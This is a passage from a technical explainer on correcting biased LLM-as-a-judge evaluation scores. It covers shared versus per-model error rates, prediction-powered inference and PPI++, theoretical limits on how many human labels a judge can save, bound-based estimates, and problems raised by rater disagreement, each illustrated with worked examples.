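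Suppose that two models are both right 60% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.25 on model A and 0.35 on model B. The judge accepts 87.6% of A's responses and 83.6% of B's. An evaluator who measured the judge's error rates on A and reused them for B would estimate B's accuracy as (0.836 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 41%. The correction would widen the gap between two equally good models from 4 points to 19.

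Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
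| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% interval, −49 to −19, did not reveal the problem. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma were almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful.

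Fiedler recommends measuring that denominator for each model before correcting anything. This would have given a clear warning in biology. In math, the difference between the models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when there was practically none.

The regression in the Singapore study also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, but the veto's results cast some doubt on this. If the veto's overall error rates had applied to GPT-4, it would have estimated GPT-4's share of valid comments at 91.9%, which is 5.4 points too high. Its largest actual error on any model was 2.8 points, so it was probably better at catching GPT-4's bad comments than the other models'.

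### Prediction-powered inference

PPI++ in the table is a version of prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the judge's error rates at all. The judge grades every response, people label a random sample of the same model's responses, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on that sample:

estimate = judge's average on all responses + (human average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

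Suppose the judge accepts 87.6% of 10,000 responses. People label a random sample of 200 and accept 122, or 61%. The judge accepted 176 of the same 200, or 88%. Its acceptance rate on the sample was 27 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 responses is 87.6 − 27 = 60.6%.

This works whatever mistakes the judge makes, because the sample measures their total effect on the model being evaluated. The evaluator therefore needs new human labels for every model. The method is also unbiased only on average, so a single sample can give a misleading estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead by 10 points, and the interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly missed the true lead.

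With a poor judge, the plain version can be slightly less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, its standard error is 3.52 points, compared with 3.46 for the 200 labels without the judge. PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value for this judge is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 60.8%. With that value, the 200 labels and the judge's 10,000 verdicts together are as informative as about 222 labels alone.

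### At most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much a judge can save. With an unlimited number of verdicts, the human labels are worth at most this many times their number:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses random samples and right-or-wrong verdicts. Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers are (and at least half the time). In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

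For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. In the best case, all 100 of the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers. It then rejects those 100 and the 100 wrong answers, so half of its rejections are mistaken, and the labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If the judge instead makes 50 mistakes of each kind, it still agrees with people 90% of the time, but the labels are worth only 1.25 times their number.

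Real judges stayed within the limit even in many cases where the theorem doesn't apply. On MMLU, right-or-wrong verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 never doubled their value. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little.

Without a correction, such a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by whether they agree with it. A model then loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so it agrees with the judge on 95 questions. Model B gets the 80 right and 15 more, so it agrees on only 85.

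The theorem sharply limits how much an older model can help grade a newer one when grading is as hard as answering. It matters much less when grading is easier, as it is with an answer key. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from 2 to 8 if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model.

Evaluators can also choose more carefully which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and measures how closely the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. This took 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

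### Bounds instead of exact rates

An evaluator may not know a judge's exact error rates but still be confident that it accepts at least 90% of correct responses and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows from such minimums. Call them a for sensitivity and b for specificity, and let w be the observed rate. The judge accepts at least a × θ of all responses, so θ can't be more than w/a. It rejects at least b × (1 − θ), so θ can't be less than 1 − (1 − w)/b:

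1 − (1 − w)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

If this judge accepts 70% of responses, the true rate is between 62.5% and 77.8%. This method avoids the problem in Fiedler's biology test because the judge's error rates can differ between models, as long as the minimums hold for every model. The drawback is a wide range. For a judge like those in the Singapore study, with minimums of 0.96 and 0.25 and an observed rate of 87.6%, the true rate could be from 50% to 91%.

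The minimums have to come from human labels or some other outside check. Without them, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, even if a large panel of judges agrees on every response, because the judges might all be responding to the same irrelevant feature.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates from a small labeled sample, then estimate the true rate by finding the value that best fits all the data within those ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more human labels would achieve. The improvement was largest when labels were scarce. The method introduces a small bias, which becomes a problem if the ranges are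 too narrow.

### Items with more than one right label

All of these corrections assume the human label is correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether a comment refers to code that doesn't exist, but less so when it is whether a joke is offensive or a summary is concise enough. On such questions, two competent raters can disagree without either being wrong, as HealthBench's physicians sometimes did.

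Forcing each rater to choose one answer can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 40 of 100 comments could reasonably be labeled either toxic or not toxic, and people who have to choose say "not toxic" for all 40. Judge A says "toxic" for those 40 and labels the other 60 correctly. Judge B says "not toxic" for the 40 but gets 20 of the 60 clear cases wrong. Judge B agrees with people 80% of the time and Judge A only 60%, although Judge A has made no real mistakes.

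Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual approach selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for several reasonable answers.

Another common practice is to combine several people's ratings into one, usually the median. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reexamined three sets of ratings of programmers' work. In one set, six people rated how well each of 400 descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the descriptions. For nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least 2 points apart.

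The median of several people's ratings is steadier than any one person's ratings, so comparing a judge with the median is an easier test than comparing people with each other. He and colleagues therefore left out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the rest. By this standard, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges.

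Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters will agree poorly. This may be why some judges still seemed to do better than people on the items that people disagreed about most. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place for summaries of code, that person also appeared to do better than the other raters.

When raters disagree, prediction-powered inference can still estimate how often a randomly chosen rater would accept the model's responses, provided that each label comes from a rater chosen at random. The formula with sensitivity and specificity is then harder to interpret, because someone must first divide the responses into right and wrong.
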